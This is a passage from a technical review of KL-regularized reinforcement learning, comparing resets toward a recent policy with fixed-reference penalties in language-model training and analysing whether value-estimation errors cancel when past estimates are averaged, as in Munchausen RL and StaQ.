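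When the ratio is moderate, the gradient can be small only near the target, but when the ratio is enormous, as after a coverage collapse, the gradient can almost vanish far from the target.

Small steps alone do not give this protection. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that an on-policy gradient update already stays close to the current policy without an explicit penalty. But REINFORCE takes such small steps in the example above and still loses its coverage. With only one gradient step per round, the previous-policy penalty has no effect, because the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$ is zero at $\pi = \pi_t$. The learner must take several steps toward each target for the penalty to change their direction.

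Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference in a simulation with exact gradients. The best of 102 responses has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/16, and the runner-up has reward 0.8 and starts with probability 1/3. REINFORCE with a fixed-reference penalty of $\tau = 0.042$ first reaches an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. With $\lambda = 1.28$, this takes 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 steps with a reset every 10. So when the runner-up is clearly worse than the best response, resets speed up learning by a factor of up to 14, which is useful but far from exponential.

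### Exact mirror descent from a base model

If the learner reaches the target in every round, the general closed form derived earlier applies, with the base model as the starting policy and the same reward every time:

$$\pi_t(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The policy after $t$ rounds is also the exact solution for a fixed-reference penalty of weight $\tau = \lambda/t$. A hundred rounds with $\lambda = 1$ lead to the same policy as a single maximization with $\tau = 0.01$, but in steps small enough for gradient ascent.

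Let $p_t$ be the probability of an optimal response to some prompt after $t$ rounds, $r^*$ the highest reward for that prompt, and $J(\pi_t)$ the expected one. The formula for the update implies

$$\frac{r^* - J(\pi_{t+1})}{\lambda} \;\le\; \log\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}.$$

So a round that still leaves a large loss must have increased the probability of an optimal response by a large factor. Summed over $t$ rounds, the right side is $\log(p_t/p_0)$, which is at most $\log(1/p_0)$ because no probability exceeds 1. The expected reward never falls, so the last loss is the smallest, and

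$$r^* - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{t}\log\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

The loss averaged over prompts is at most $\lambda\log\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}/t$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a base model that succeeds once in 100 tries, the bound is $4.6/t$, which drops below 0.1 after 47 rounds. If all other responses have reward 0, the loss itself drops below 0.1 after seven rounds.

The older bounds contain $\log|A|$, the logarithm of the number of actions, instead of $\log(1/p_0)$. There are $100{,}000^{1{,}000}$ sequences of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so $\log|A|$ is about 11,500 nats (units of the natural logarithm), while $\log(1/p_0)$ is 4.6 nats for the base model. In the one-step problem with $\lambda = 1$, the start-up term of Vieillard and colleagues' bound is then about $46{,}000/t$ and needs about 460,000 updates to fall below 0.1. Their theorem assumes a uniform starting policy,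 which would write random tokens. If just one sequence is optimal, such a policy has $p_0 = 1/|A|$, so $\log(1/p_0)$ equals $\log|A|$. The improvement in the new bound therefore comes from the base model giving optimal sequences more probability than a uniform policy does.

### What the guarantees cover

The learner cannot reach its targets exactly, and the errors of successive rounds add up. Huang and colleagues show that $\sqrt{p_t}$ falls short of $\sqrt{p_0}$ by at most the sum of the square roots of the KL divergences between each new policy and its target. Their main theorem therefore requires every round to end within

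$$\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

of its target in KL divergence, where $T$ is now the number of rounds. The final loss is then at most $\lambda\log(2\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}})/T$, and on most prompts no policy along the way gives the optimal responses less than half their original probability. For $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}} = 100$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this means 53 rounds, a tolerance of about $10^{-8}$, and protection for at least 78% of prompts. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

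Several algorithms can provably meet such conditions. Most of the proofs assume that the logits and the reward are linear functions of the same fixed features of prompt and response. In the table, $B$ is the largest feature norm times the norm of the reward's coefficients, and $R$ is the largest absolute reward. The last two columns give only the dependence on $\Delta$, without logarithms.

| Algorithm | Method in each round | $\lambda$ | Gradient steps | Samples |
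|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Gradient ascent on the penalized reward | $B$ | $\Delta^{-3}$ | $\Delta^{-3}$ |
| PPO-Lite | The same objective with clipping | $R$ | no general bound | $\Delta^{-3}$ |
| KimiPO | Regression, using the mean reward as baseline | of order $\Delta^{-1/2}$ | $\Delta^{-7/2}$ | $\Delta^{-7/2}$ |
| KimiPO-Norm | Regression, using an estimated normalizer | of order $B$ | $\Delta^{-3}$ | $\Delta^{-4}$ |
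| Rebel-OnPolicy | Regression on pairs of responses | $2B/\log(2\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}})$ | $\Delta^{-3}$ | $\Delta^{-3}$ |

At the target, $\lambda\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ equals the reward minus an unknown number that depends only on the prompt, so the regression methods fit the log ratio to the reward by least squares. They differ in how they handle the unknown number. The Kimi variants, modeled on the training of the Kimi language models, only approximate it. PPO-Lite clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, as PPO does, which limits the influence of any single response. Its sample bound does not need linear features, but it assumes the learner can nearly maximize the clipped objective.

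PPO-NoClip takes on the order of $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}B^3/\Delta^3$ gradient steps, or 100,000 in the example if $B = 1$. The number of gradient steps is proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$, whereas the number of rounds grows only with its logarithm, so a base model that almost never succeeds still takes many gradient steps to train. It is an open question whether clipping without a KL penalty can preserve coverage.

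### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both accounts support a penalty toward a recent policy over a constant penalty toward the base model, and developers had adopted such penalties for other reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot because the KL term otherwise comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to give shorter answers, refreshes the reference to keep the policy from changing too abruptly and forgetting how to reason. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of past weights as the reference, which acts as a gradual reset.

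The two explanations are compatible. Suppose the learner updates its policy exactly but uses noisy rewards $r + \epsilon_j$ in round $j$. In dual averaging form, its policy after $t$ rounds maximizes the average estimated reward minus $(\lambda/t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$. Comparing this policy with the base model restricted to optimal responses, whose KL divergence from the base model is $\log(1/p_0)$, gives

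$$r^* - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{t}\log\frac{1}{p_0} + 2\,\Big\|\frac1t\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\epsilon_j\Big\|_\infty .$$

The first term is Huang and colleagues' bound, and the second contains the averaged error. For a learner that solves the fixed-reference problem exactly with $\tau = \lambda/t$, the first term is the same, but the second contains only the latest error. So with exact updates, a moving reference helps only if the rewards are noisy. The benefit Huang and colleagues describe appears with exact rewards, but only if the learner has to find each update by gradient ascent.

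The two accounts also differ on the strength of the penalty. A small $\lambda$ is best with exact updates, as in the bound of Vieillard and colleagues, but with gradient steps it moves the target far from the current policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, a response can become up to $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely in one round, a factor of 2.7 for $\lambda = 1$ and 22,000 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The optimization account therefore predicts that performance gets worse when $\lambda$ is too small, even without noise.

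### An experiment to tell them apart

Removing the penalty is not enough to show whether it helps by averaging errors or by making optimization easier. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO learned sparse-reward tasks with a penalty toward the policy that generated the current batch, but without the penalty its error rose during training. This result fits both accounts, as well as the paper's own explanation that the penalty keeps the policy close to the data when the learner reuses a batch.

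A better comparison keeps the base model as a fixed reference and lowers its weight to $\lambda/i$ in round $i$. If all previous rounds have converged and the rewards are exact, the target is the same as with resets. Each penalized objective equals a constant minus its weight times the KL divergence from the target, so the two objectives differ only by a constant and a factor of $i$. With a learning rate $i$ times as large, the falling penalty gives the same gradient steps as resets. The gradual approach preserves coverage in this case, and it does not require a moving reference.

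*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) made nearly this comparison with a learned reward model. The falling penalty did clearly better than a constant one, as the optimization account predicts, but worse than resets. The paper suggests that resets keep the policy in a region where the reward model is accurate. That cannot explain the gap if every round converges, because resets and the falling penalty then have the same targets. The gap could come from rounds that did not converge, the scale of the gradients or noise, and the experiment does not separate these.

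A cleaner test would add noise to exact rewards, using tasks with an automatic checker, such as math problems with known answers. The noise could be fresh each time the learner scores a response, or frozen so that the same response always gets the same error. Three learners would train with equal numbers of samples and gradient steps: one with a constant weak fixed-reference penalty, one with a falling penalty and a rescaled learning rate, and one with resets.

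| Comparison | Exact rewards | Frozen noise | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling penalty against constant weak penalty | better if coverage matters | better if coverage matters | better if coverage matters |
| Resets against falling penalty | no difference | no difference | better if averaging matters |

The experimenter should also estimate coverage during training by sampling many responses to the same prompts. If Huang and colleagues are right, the constant-penalty learner should lose coverage of the optimal responses before its reward stops rising. Each round has to run long enough to converge, or the last two learners will differ even without noise. A learner that takes many small gradient steps on fresh samples already averages some noise in its weights, whatever its reference, so the advantage of resets under fresh noise may be smaller than the formula for exact updates implies.

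## Whether errors at successive iterations cancel

The averaged bounds contain a signed sum of evaluation errors, which is small only if errors from different iterations offset one another. A common sufficient condition is that each error has expected value zero whatever the earlier errors were. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) call this a mild assumption in *Geometric Value Iteration*. The assumption holds for a learner that keeps a table of values and draws fresh samples from a simulator at every iteration. Davey and colleagues doubt that it holds for neural networks, because successive networks share weights and training data.

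### Systematic, slowly changing and fresh errors

For one state and one action, the error can be split into three parts:

$$\epsilon_k = b + d_k + n_k .$$

The systematic error $b$ is the same at every iteration. The slowly changing error $d_k$ averages to zero in the long run, but each value is close to the one before. The fresh noise $n_k$ has mean zero and does not depend on the past. The moving average $E_k = \beta E_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\epsilon_k$ eventually contains all of $b$.

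For the slowly changing part, suppose that successive errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and that errors $i$ iterations apart have correlation $\rho^i$. In the long run the average has the same variance $V$ at every iteration, so

$$V = \beta^2 V + (1-\beta)^2\sigma^2 + 2\beta(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Cov}(E_{k-1}, d_k).$$

The covariance is $(1-\beta)(\rho + \beta\rho^2 + \beta^2\rho^3 + \dots)\sigma^2 = (1-\beta)\rho\sigma^2/(1-\beta\rho)$. Solving for $V$ gives

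$$V = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta\rho}{1-\beta\rho}\;\sigma^2 .$$

The first fraction is the usual factor for errors that are independent across iterations, and the second is the factor by which correlation increases the variance. The table shows how much of the variance remains after averaging.

| $\beta$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
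| 0.5 | 33% | 56% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.97 | 1.5% | 4.4% | 22% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9% | 50% |

When $\rho$ equals $\beta$, about half of the variance remains. Averaging therefore reduces the variance substantially only if it covers a much longer period than the errors persist. With $\rho = 0.9$, reducing the variance to 5% requires $\beta \approx 0.994$, which averages over about 170 estimates, compared with 10 for $\beta = 0.9$. A start-up term that shrinks as $\beta^k$ then takes about 800 iterations to fall a hundredfold, instead of 44.

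Without the entropy bonus, the learner uses a plain average, and any slowly changing error eventually averages out. But with $\rho = 0.9$, every 19 estimates count as only one independent estimate. After 1,000 iterations, the typical error of the average is 14% of a single error, compared with 3% if the errors were independent.

Real errors presumably combine systematic error, slowly changing error and fresh noise. Suppose that 20% of the mean squared error is systematic, 30% is slowly changing with $\rho = 0.9$, and 50% is fresh noise. With $\beta = 0.9$, the root-mean-square size of the averaged error is 61% of the original. Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 lowers it to 48%, but no value of $\beta$ can lower it below about 45%, because averaging does not reduce the systematic part.

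The formula assumes that the typical error size stays constant, but errors often shrink as a learner improves. The estimates in the moving average have a mean age of $\beta/(1-\beta) = \lambda/\tau$ iterations, so the average still includes older, larger errors. If an error keeps its sign and shrinks by 5% per iteration, the averaged error with $\beta = 0.9$ is 1.9 times as large as the latest one.

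### Why a deep learner's errors persist

How much of an old error bootstrapping carries forward depends on $m$, the number of Bellman steps per iteration. With a regression error $e_k$, the new estimate differs from the true Q-function of the current policy by

$$q_k - Q^{\pi_k} = (\gamma P\pi_k)^m\,(q_{k-1} - Q^{\pi_k}) + e_k .$$

If the policy has hardly changed, the bracket nearly equals the previous error, and up to $\gamma^m$ of it carries over. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 99% with $m = 1$, 90% with $m = 10$ and 37% with $m = 100$. These are upper limits because the operator also averages errors over possible next states, where they may have different signs. The inherited part matters for the policy iteration bounds. In value iteration, $\epsilon_k$ is $e_k$, and successive errors are correlated only if the regression errors are.

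Regression errors can be correlated because the learner usually starts each fit from the previous network. Where the data provide little information about the right value, the new network tends to keep the old prediction. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) makes this point about learners that train on a fixed dataset. It adds that reusing the data also causes errors to repeat. If the dataset happens to contain an unusually high reward for some action, every new estimate overrates that action. This error comes from the random sample of data, but it is systematic within a training run.

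When errors overrate some actions, the policy moves toward those actions, and the evaluation step spreads their inflated values to the states that lead to them. Errors that do not depend on the policy can be treated as extra rewards. A learner with a constant error $b$ therefore optimizes the true reward plus $b$, and averaging only helps it solve that altered problem more precisely. The same happens when a language model is trained with a fixed reward model.

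A learner that collects new data often replaces its old samples slowly. In the main experiments of Davey and colleagues, the learner adds a new Q-function every 5,000 steps and trains on a replay buffer of the last 50,000 transitions. Each fit therefore shares 90% of its data with the previous fit and none with the fit ten iterations earlier. If sampling errors are correlated in proportion to the shared data, their correlation falls from 0.9 for fits one iteration apart to zero for fits ten apart. An average with $\beta = 0.9$ then leaves 38% of the variance of a single error, and one with $\beta = 0.97$ leaves 14%. With entirely new data at each iteration, the figures would be 5% and 1.5%. So a replay buffer of this size delays the cancellation of sampling noise but does not prevent it.

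New data may also let the learner discover that an action is worse than it looked. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* relies on this when it says that fresh data prevent the repeated exploitation of errors. However, *DisCor* (2020) argues that data collection during training may fail to correct errors in the Q-function, and that this problem is distinct from the size of the replay buffer.

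The remaining source is the function class, whose errors tend to recur when the penalty keeps successive policies similar. A heavier penalty can therefore increase $\rho$ as well as $\beta$.

This can undo much of the benefit. Suppose that $1-\rho = c\,(1-\beta)$ with $c$ constant, so that how long errors persist grows in proportion to the learner's memory. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the share of the variance that remains approaches $1/(1+c)$, so even a very heavy penalty leaves about one half for $c = 1$ and one quarter for $c = 3$. Once the policy settles, the target hardly changes, and this part of the error becomes systematic.

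### Errors measured against exact values

Measuring evaluation errors requires the exact Q-function, which is impractical to compute in most problems that call for neural networks. *ShinRL* (Kitamura and Yonetani, 2021) computes it for small control tasks by dividing each task into a finite number of states, listing every state-action pair and using sparse matrices. A neural network can still learn the same task from observations.

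Davey and colleagues used this software on Pendulum, where the learner must swing a pendulum upright, and MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Their learner ran value iteration with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.03$, so $\beta$ was 0.97 and the average covered about 34 estimates. At each iteration, a network trained for 5,000 gradient steps on targets computed from the previous estimate, and the policy update was exact. They then computed the max norm of the weighted average of the last $M$ errors and subtracted the max norm of the latest error. They repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. The difference became negative as training went on, so the averaged error was smaller than the latest one.

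This is the most direct evidence for the averaging account, because the errors come from a real network rather than artificial noise. It rules out the worst case, where the error is the same at every iteration, and shows that the lag from old, larger errors did not outweigh the benefit of averaging in these tasks.

The difference between the sizes of the averaged error and the latest error can be negative even when errors are strongly correlated. If the typical size of the errors is stable, the triangle inequality implies that the averaged error will be smaller than the latest one on average unless the errors are practically identical. With $\beta = 0.97$, the typical averaged error is 12% of a single error for independent errors, 47% for $\rho = 0.9$ and 87% for $\rho = 0.99$, so the difference is negative in all three cases. Davey and colleagues plot only this difference, so readers can't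 tell from the plot what fraction of the error remained.

The norm of the averaged error can shrink even when no errors have opposite signs. Suppose the learner overrates one action by 0.01 at odd iterations and another by 0.01 at even iterations. The error at each iteration has norm 0.01, but the average over many iterations is about 0.005 for each action. The bound improves, yet both actions remain overrated. If the state has only these two actions, the remaining error is the same for both and does not affect the choice between them. If there is a third, the learner will still favor the first two over it.

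It is also unclear which error the experiment measured. Davey and colleagues write that they computed the exact Q-function of the current policy at each iteration, along with the evaluation error. In their theorem for value iteration, the error is the distance from one exact Bellman step, which can be computed without that Q-function. If they instead measured the distance from the policy's Q-function, their errors include error inherited through bootstrapping, and the average is not the one in the bound. The experiment appears in a supplement that, by its own description, was not necessarily peer reviewed.

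The same kind of experiment could answer the question more fully. For each state, one would remove the error common to all actions, average the remainder over many late iterations to estimate $b$, subtract that estimate, and compute how the remaining errors correlate across iterations at several distances. Repeating this with a newly initialized network at each iteration, and separately with new data at each iteration, would show how much of the correlation comes from reusing the network and how much from reusing data.

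Kitamura and Yonetani tested the penalty in a maze, adding fresh Gaussian noise with mean zero to the values at every iteration. Value iteration with the penalty easily reached the optimum despite the noise. This confirms the theorem for fresh noise, as Vieillard and colleagues had already done with random tabular problems, but it does not show what a network's errors look like.

In another experiment, they trained networks on MountainCar by deep Q-learning, a form of value iteration with sampled data, and compared the learned values with the optimal ones. In many states, the learner underestimated the values if it never took random actions during training and overestimated them if it took a random action 10% of the time. Errors that have the same sign across many states at the end of training are unlikely to be mostly fresh noise. Correcting the overestimation with double Q-learning, which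 trains two Q-functions on different samples, made most values more accurate, but not those of some state-action pairs that the learner had never visited.

Both uncorrected learners still solved the task, with similar training losses. A policy can score well as long as the value estimates rank the actions correctly in the states it visits, so a high score is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

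### What scores can reveal about errors

The earliest large tests of the averaging account with neural networks relied on scores. In 2020, Vieillard and colleagues added KL penalties and entropy bonuses to the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network and a replay buffer. They varied the weights of both terms on Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and on the Atari game Asterix. They averaged each result over 10 seeds on Cartpole and 3 on Asterix. On both tasks, some regularized learners scored higher than plain DQN.

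Cancellation of errors would produce such a result, but so would several other effects of the penalty. A policy that changes slowly stays closer to the data in the replay buffer, which makes its values easier to estimate. A softer policy also explores more. In the experiments with neural networks, the penalty may help optimization in the way Huang and colleagues describe. Separating these effects would require measuring the errors along with the scores.

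The small number of seeds on Asterix makes it hard to say which weights are best. If the scores of individual runs have standard deviation $s$, an average over 3 seeds has a standard error of $0.58s$. Among 25 equally good settings, the highest-scoring one would beat their true mean by about $1.1s$ by chance, or about $0.6s$ with 10 seeds. The sweeps are therefore better evidence that regularization can help than that a particular $\lambda$ is optimal.

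*Averaged-DQN* (2016) describes two kinds of instability in DQN, which hint that it suffers from both short-lived and lasting errors. On the Atari game Breakout, the average score occasionally dropped sharply and usually recovered by the next evaluation. On Asterix, another Atari game, performance leveled off after 20 million frames and then slowly declined. Averaging over past estimates should help against sudden drops if errors in single estimates cause them, but it can do little about a slow decline caused by errors that persist or grow.

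*Averaged-DQN* averages past Q-functions to compute the training targets, whereas the previous-policy penalty uses the average to choose actions. In both cases, the variance falls most when the errors of the stored networks are only weakly correlated.

### Penalties that depend on the size of the error

With a constant $\lambda$ and no entropy bonus, a very bad estimate has the same weight as a good one. Kitamura and colleagues propose to increase the penalty when the error is large:

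$$\lambda_k = \max\big(\alpha_1\|\epsilon_k\|_\infty,\; \alpha_2\lambda_{k-1}\big),$$

where $\alpha_1$ is positive and $\alpha_2$ is slightly below 1. After a large error, the penalty jumps and then declines gradually. Each estimate then has a weight of $w_j = 1/\lambda_j$ in the policy.

For value iteration with the KL penalty in both steps, they prove that the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\big\|\sum_{j=1}^k w_j\epsilon_j\big\|_\infty + \big(w_0 + w_{k+1} + \sum_{j=0}^k |w_{j+1}-w_j|\big)\,q_{\max} + \gamma\ln|A|}{\sum_{j=0}^k w_j},$$

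where $q_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of any estimate. With constant weights this is essentially the bound of Vieillard and colleagues. The sum of the changes in the weights is new, and it grows if the penalty goes up and down a lot.

Unequal weights help when the sizes of the errors vary. Suppose the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 at half of the iterations and 0.1 at the other half. Compared with equal weights, weights inversely proportional to the standard deviation reduce the typical averaged error to about a quarter, and the optimal weights, which are inversely proportional to the variance, reduce it to about a fifth.

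Kitamura and colleagues illustrate their method with errors that do not cancel because they are never negative. The error is a random number between 0 and 100 at every 100th iteration and zero at all others, so a plain average approaches 0.5. If each nonzero error equals its mean of 50, the proposed rule with $\alpha_1 = 2$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ reduces the weighted average to about 0.00015, because the penalty has become very small by the end of each error-free stretch.

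However, the changes in the weights then contribute about $0.2\,q_{\max}$ to the fraction in the bound, no matter how long the learner runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this contribution alone allows a loss of $4q_{\max}$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A slower decline with $\alpha_2 = 0.99$ reduces the contribution to $0.02\,q_{\max}$ but leaves an averaged error of 0.29.

The method works much better in practice than this bound implies. In randomly generated five-by-five mazes with errors of this kind, the learner came close to the optimal policy after about 50 iterations and then kept its loss below 0.001. With a constant $\lambda$ of 50, this took about 1,000 iterations. With $\lambda = 30$, the learner was faster, but its loss repeatedly rose above 0.01. Part of the difference in speed is unrelated to averaging, because the first large error occurs at iteration 100 and a light penalty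 is best until then. Kitamura and colleagues also tuned $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for this problem, where the size of each error was known.

In deep reinforcement learning the size of the error is unknown, so Kitamura and colleagues use the largest temporal-difference error in a batch instead. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the network's prediction and its bootstrapped target. It is an imperfect substitute because a random reward can cause a large gap even if the prediction is exactly right on average. The gap is also small when the network has closely fitted a wrong target, so a lasting error of this kind would not trigger a heavier penalty.

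They compared the method against constant penalties on three control tasks, with 5 seeds each and without the target network that usually stabilizes training. Learning was more stable on Cartpole and on a version of Pendulum with five actions, but they report no gain in stability on LunarLander. They attribute the smaller temporal-difference errors to the algorithm giving less weight to bootstrapped values after a large error. This limits how far a bad estimate can spread, so learning may become more stable even if the errors do not cancel.

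Nor does the rule help against a purely systematic error, because $\lambda_k$ then settles at a constant and all later estimates get equal weight.

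## Whether averaging survives an approximate policy update

The error-averaging bounds assume exact policy updates. A neural policy only approximates these updates, so its record of past estimates also contains update errors.

### How an update error enters the record

Let $e_{k+1}(a)$ be the difference between the log-probability that the policy network gives to action $a$ after the update and the one in the exact solution. Then

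$$\log\pi_{k+1}(a) = \beta\log\pi_k(a) + \frac{q_k(a)}{\lambda+\tau} + e_{k+1}(a) + \text{constant}.$$

Starting from the uniform policy and substituting backwards as before gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\,(1-\beta)\sum_{j=0}^{k}\beta^{\,k-j}\big[q_j(a) + (\lambda+\tau)\,e_{j+1}(a)\big]\Big).$$

An update error of size $e$ thus has the same effect on the policy as an evaluation error of size $(\lambda+\tau)e$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.02$, an error of 0.1 in a log-probability counts as an evaluation error of 0.012. Update errors average out if they vary independently around zero, but not if they recur at every update.

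Stopping the policy update early is a common and harmless error. If each log-probability moves only a fraction $f$ of the way to its target, the result is the exact solution for a larger $\lambda$, with $\lambda+\tau$ replaced by $(\lambda+\tau)/f$. In the example, stopping halfway is equivalent to raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.22. The policy still follows an average, but over 12 estimates instead of six.

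However, gradient steps rarely move the same fraction of the way to the exact solution for every action, and they are least reliable for rare actions. If the exact solution gives an action probability 0.001 and the network gives it 0.0001, the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.0007. The penalized objective is below its maximum by $\lambda+\tau$ times this divergence, or 0.00008, so the mistake barely changes the training loss. But the log-probability is off by 2.3, which is equivalent to an evaluation error of 0.28.

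### The extra error floor

Zhan and colleagues measure the update error by this shortfall. They assume that in every state the new policy comes within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ of the maximum of the penalized objective. For an entropy bonus, this adds

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[1+\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\Big)\Big]\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$$

to the error floor that did not depend on $\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.02$ and evaluation errors of 0.01, that floor was 0.585. A shortfall of 0.001 adds 0.33 without the previous-policy penalty, 1.95 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 33 with $\lambda = 2$. The last figure is more than three times the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

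The comparison holds $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ fixed, which may bias it against heavy penalties. A larger $\lambda$ puts the target closer to the current policy, so the same number of gradient steps may leave a smaller shortfall.

The theorem also does not cover a neural learner whose only record of past estimates is its policy network. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues stores the weighted sum of past estimates separately and computes the next penalty from that sum, not from the inexact policy. An update error can make one policy worse, but it is not added to the sum. Without a separate sum, the learner has to compute the penalty from the inexact policy, so update errors can carry over into later updates.

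*A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) analyzes a learner that fits a single function to the sum of the current estimate and the scaled log-probabilities of the old policy. The gap between the two determines the error floor. The analysis averages this gap over the states that the old, new and optimal policies visit and the actions they choose, so the gap matters less at states and actions that none of them reaches.

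### Putting the log-policy into the reward

Munchausen reinforcement learning, which Nino Vieillard, Olivier Pietquin and Matthieu Geist introduced in 2020, also stores this sum in one network, but trains the network as an ordinary Q-function. The learner adds the scaled log-probability of the action to the reward. In the notation used here, with $\Psi_k$ for the network's output,

$$\pi_{k+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\Psi_k}{\lambda+\tau}\Big),$$

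$$\Psi_{k+1} = r + \lambda\log\pi_{k+1} + \gamma P\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_{k+1}\big(\Psi_k - (\lambda+\tau)\log\pi_{k+1}\big)\Big] + \epsilon_{k+1}.$$

No previous-policy penalty appears in either line. To find it, define $q_k = \Psi_k - \lambda\log\pi_k$. The first line then becomes

$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{q_k + \lambda\log\pi_k}{\lambda+\tau}\Big) = \pi_k^{\beta}\,\exp\Big(\frac{q_k}{\lambda+\tau}\Big),$$

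which is the exact penalized update with an entropy bonus. Subtracting $\lambda\log\pi_{k+1}$ from both sides of the second line and replacing $\Psi_k$ by $q_k + \lambda\log\pi_k$ gives

$$q_{k+1} = r + \gamma P\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_{k+1}\,q_k - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k) + \tau H(\pi_{k+1})\Big] + \epsilon_{k+1}.$$

This is value iteration with the KL penalty in both steps, the scheme for which Vieillard and colleagues proved their averaged bounds. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same rewriting, with coefficient $\alpha = \beta$ and temperature $\lambda+\tau$. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) works through the case $\alpha = 1$, where $\tau$ is zero and the policy follows a plain sum of past estimates.

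The learner can compute the softmax of $\Psi_k$ exactly, so it needs no policy network and makes no separate update error. The regression becomes harder instead, because at every iteration the network has to reproduce the information about past estimates contained in the term $\lambda\log\pi_{k+1}$ while also fitting the new estimate. Any error in reproducing that information becomes part of $\epsilon_{k+1}$.

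The training data make copying harder. In *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), the regression target for the deep version, M-DQN, includes the log-probability term only for the action the learner took, so the record for all other actions in that state depends on how the network generalizes. The values to copy also grow with the penalty. For $\beta = 0.9$, the gap between two actions in $\Psi$ can be ten times their gap in $q$, and for $\beta = 1$ it has no limit. Davey and colleagues clip the log-probability term at −1 in their version, which keeps the targets bounded but loses part of the record for very unlikely actions.

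Their M-DQN had a higher average score over 10 seeds than plain DQN on all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It scored 49 against 16 on Seaquest and 140 against 96 on Space Invaders. These gains may not be due to averaging, since M-DQN adds an entropy bonus as well as the implicit KL penalty.

### Keeping the last M value estimates

StaQ, the algorithm of Davey and colleagues, avoids copying by storing the networks themselves. After each evaluation it freezes the current Q-network and adds it to a stack, and it deletes the oldest network once the stack contains more than $M$. The policy is

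$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=k-M+1}^{k} w_j\,q_j\Big), \qquad w_j = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\beta^{\,k-j}}{1-\beta^M}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\beta^M)$ makes the weights sum to 1. Without it, the policy would be too close to uniform even if every stored estimate were exact.

In terms of the update, deletion replaces $q_k$ by

$$q_k + \frac{\beta^M}{1-\beta^M}\,(q_k - q_{k-M}).$$

The extra term acts like an error, but it shrinks as the values settle, because $q_k$ and $q_{k-M}$ then estimate nearly the same function. Davey and colleagues prove that with exact evaluation the learner still converges to the optimal policy, provided that

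$$M > \frac{1}{\log\beta}\,\log\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma)^2+4(\gamma+\gamma^2)} .$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.83$, the condition requires at least 49 networks, about eight times the effective number of estimates in the average. It gets stricter as the horizon grows. In the MinAtar experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\lambda$ was 20, with rescaled rewards. In a game with six actions, the final entropy weight gives $\beta \approx 0.989$ and an average over about 90 estimates. The condition then requires about 1,430 networks, more than the 1,000 the learner trained in a whole run of 5 million steps.

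Far fewer networks were enough in practice. Davey and colleagues ran 20 seeds per algorithm on each game and compared several values of $M$ with an exact version that never deleted a network. The second and third columns of the table follow from the formula for $\beta \approx 0.989$, and the third also assumes that errors are independent across iterations.

| $M$ | Share of the exact average's weight | Typical error that remains after averaging | Performance on MinAtar |
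|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | sometimes unstable, with collapses |
| 100 | 67% | 10% | matches the exact version in most games |
| 300 | 96% | 8% | virtually the same as the exact version in all games |
| exact | 100% | 7% | |

Overall performance improved almost steadily with $M$, with smaller gains as $M$ grew. This would be expected from averaging, since going from 100 networks to all of them lowers the remaining error only from 10% to 7%. However, part of the agreement between $M = 300$ and the exact version is automatic, because a new network was added every 5,000 steps and the two were therefore identical until step 1.5 million.

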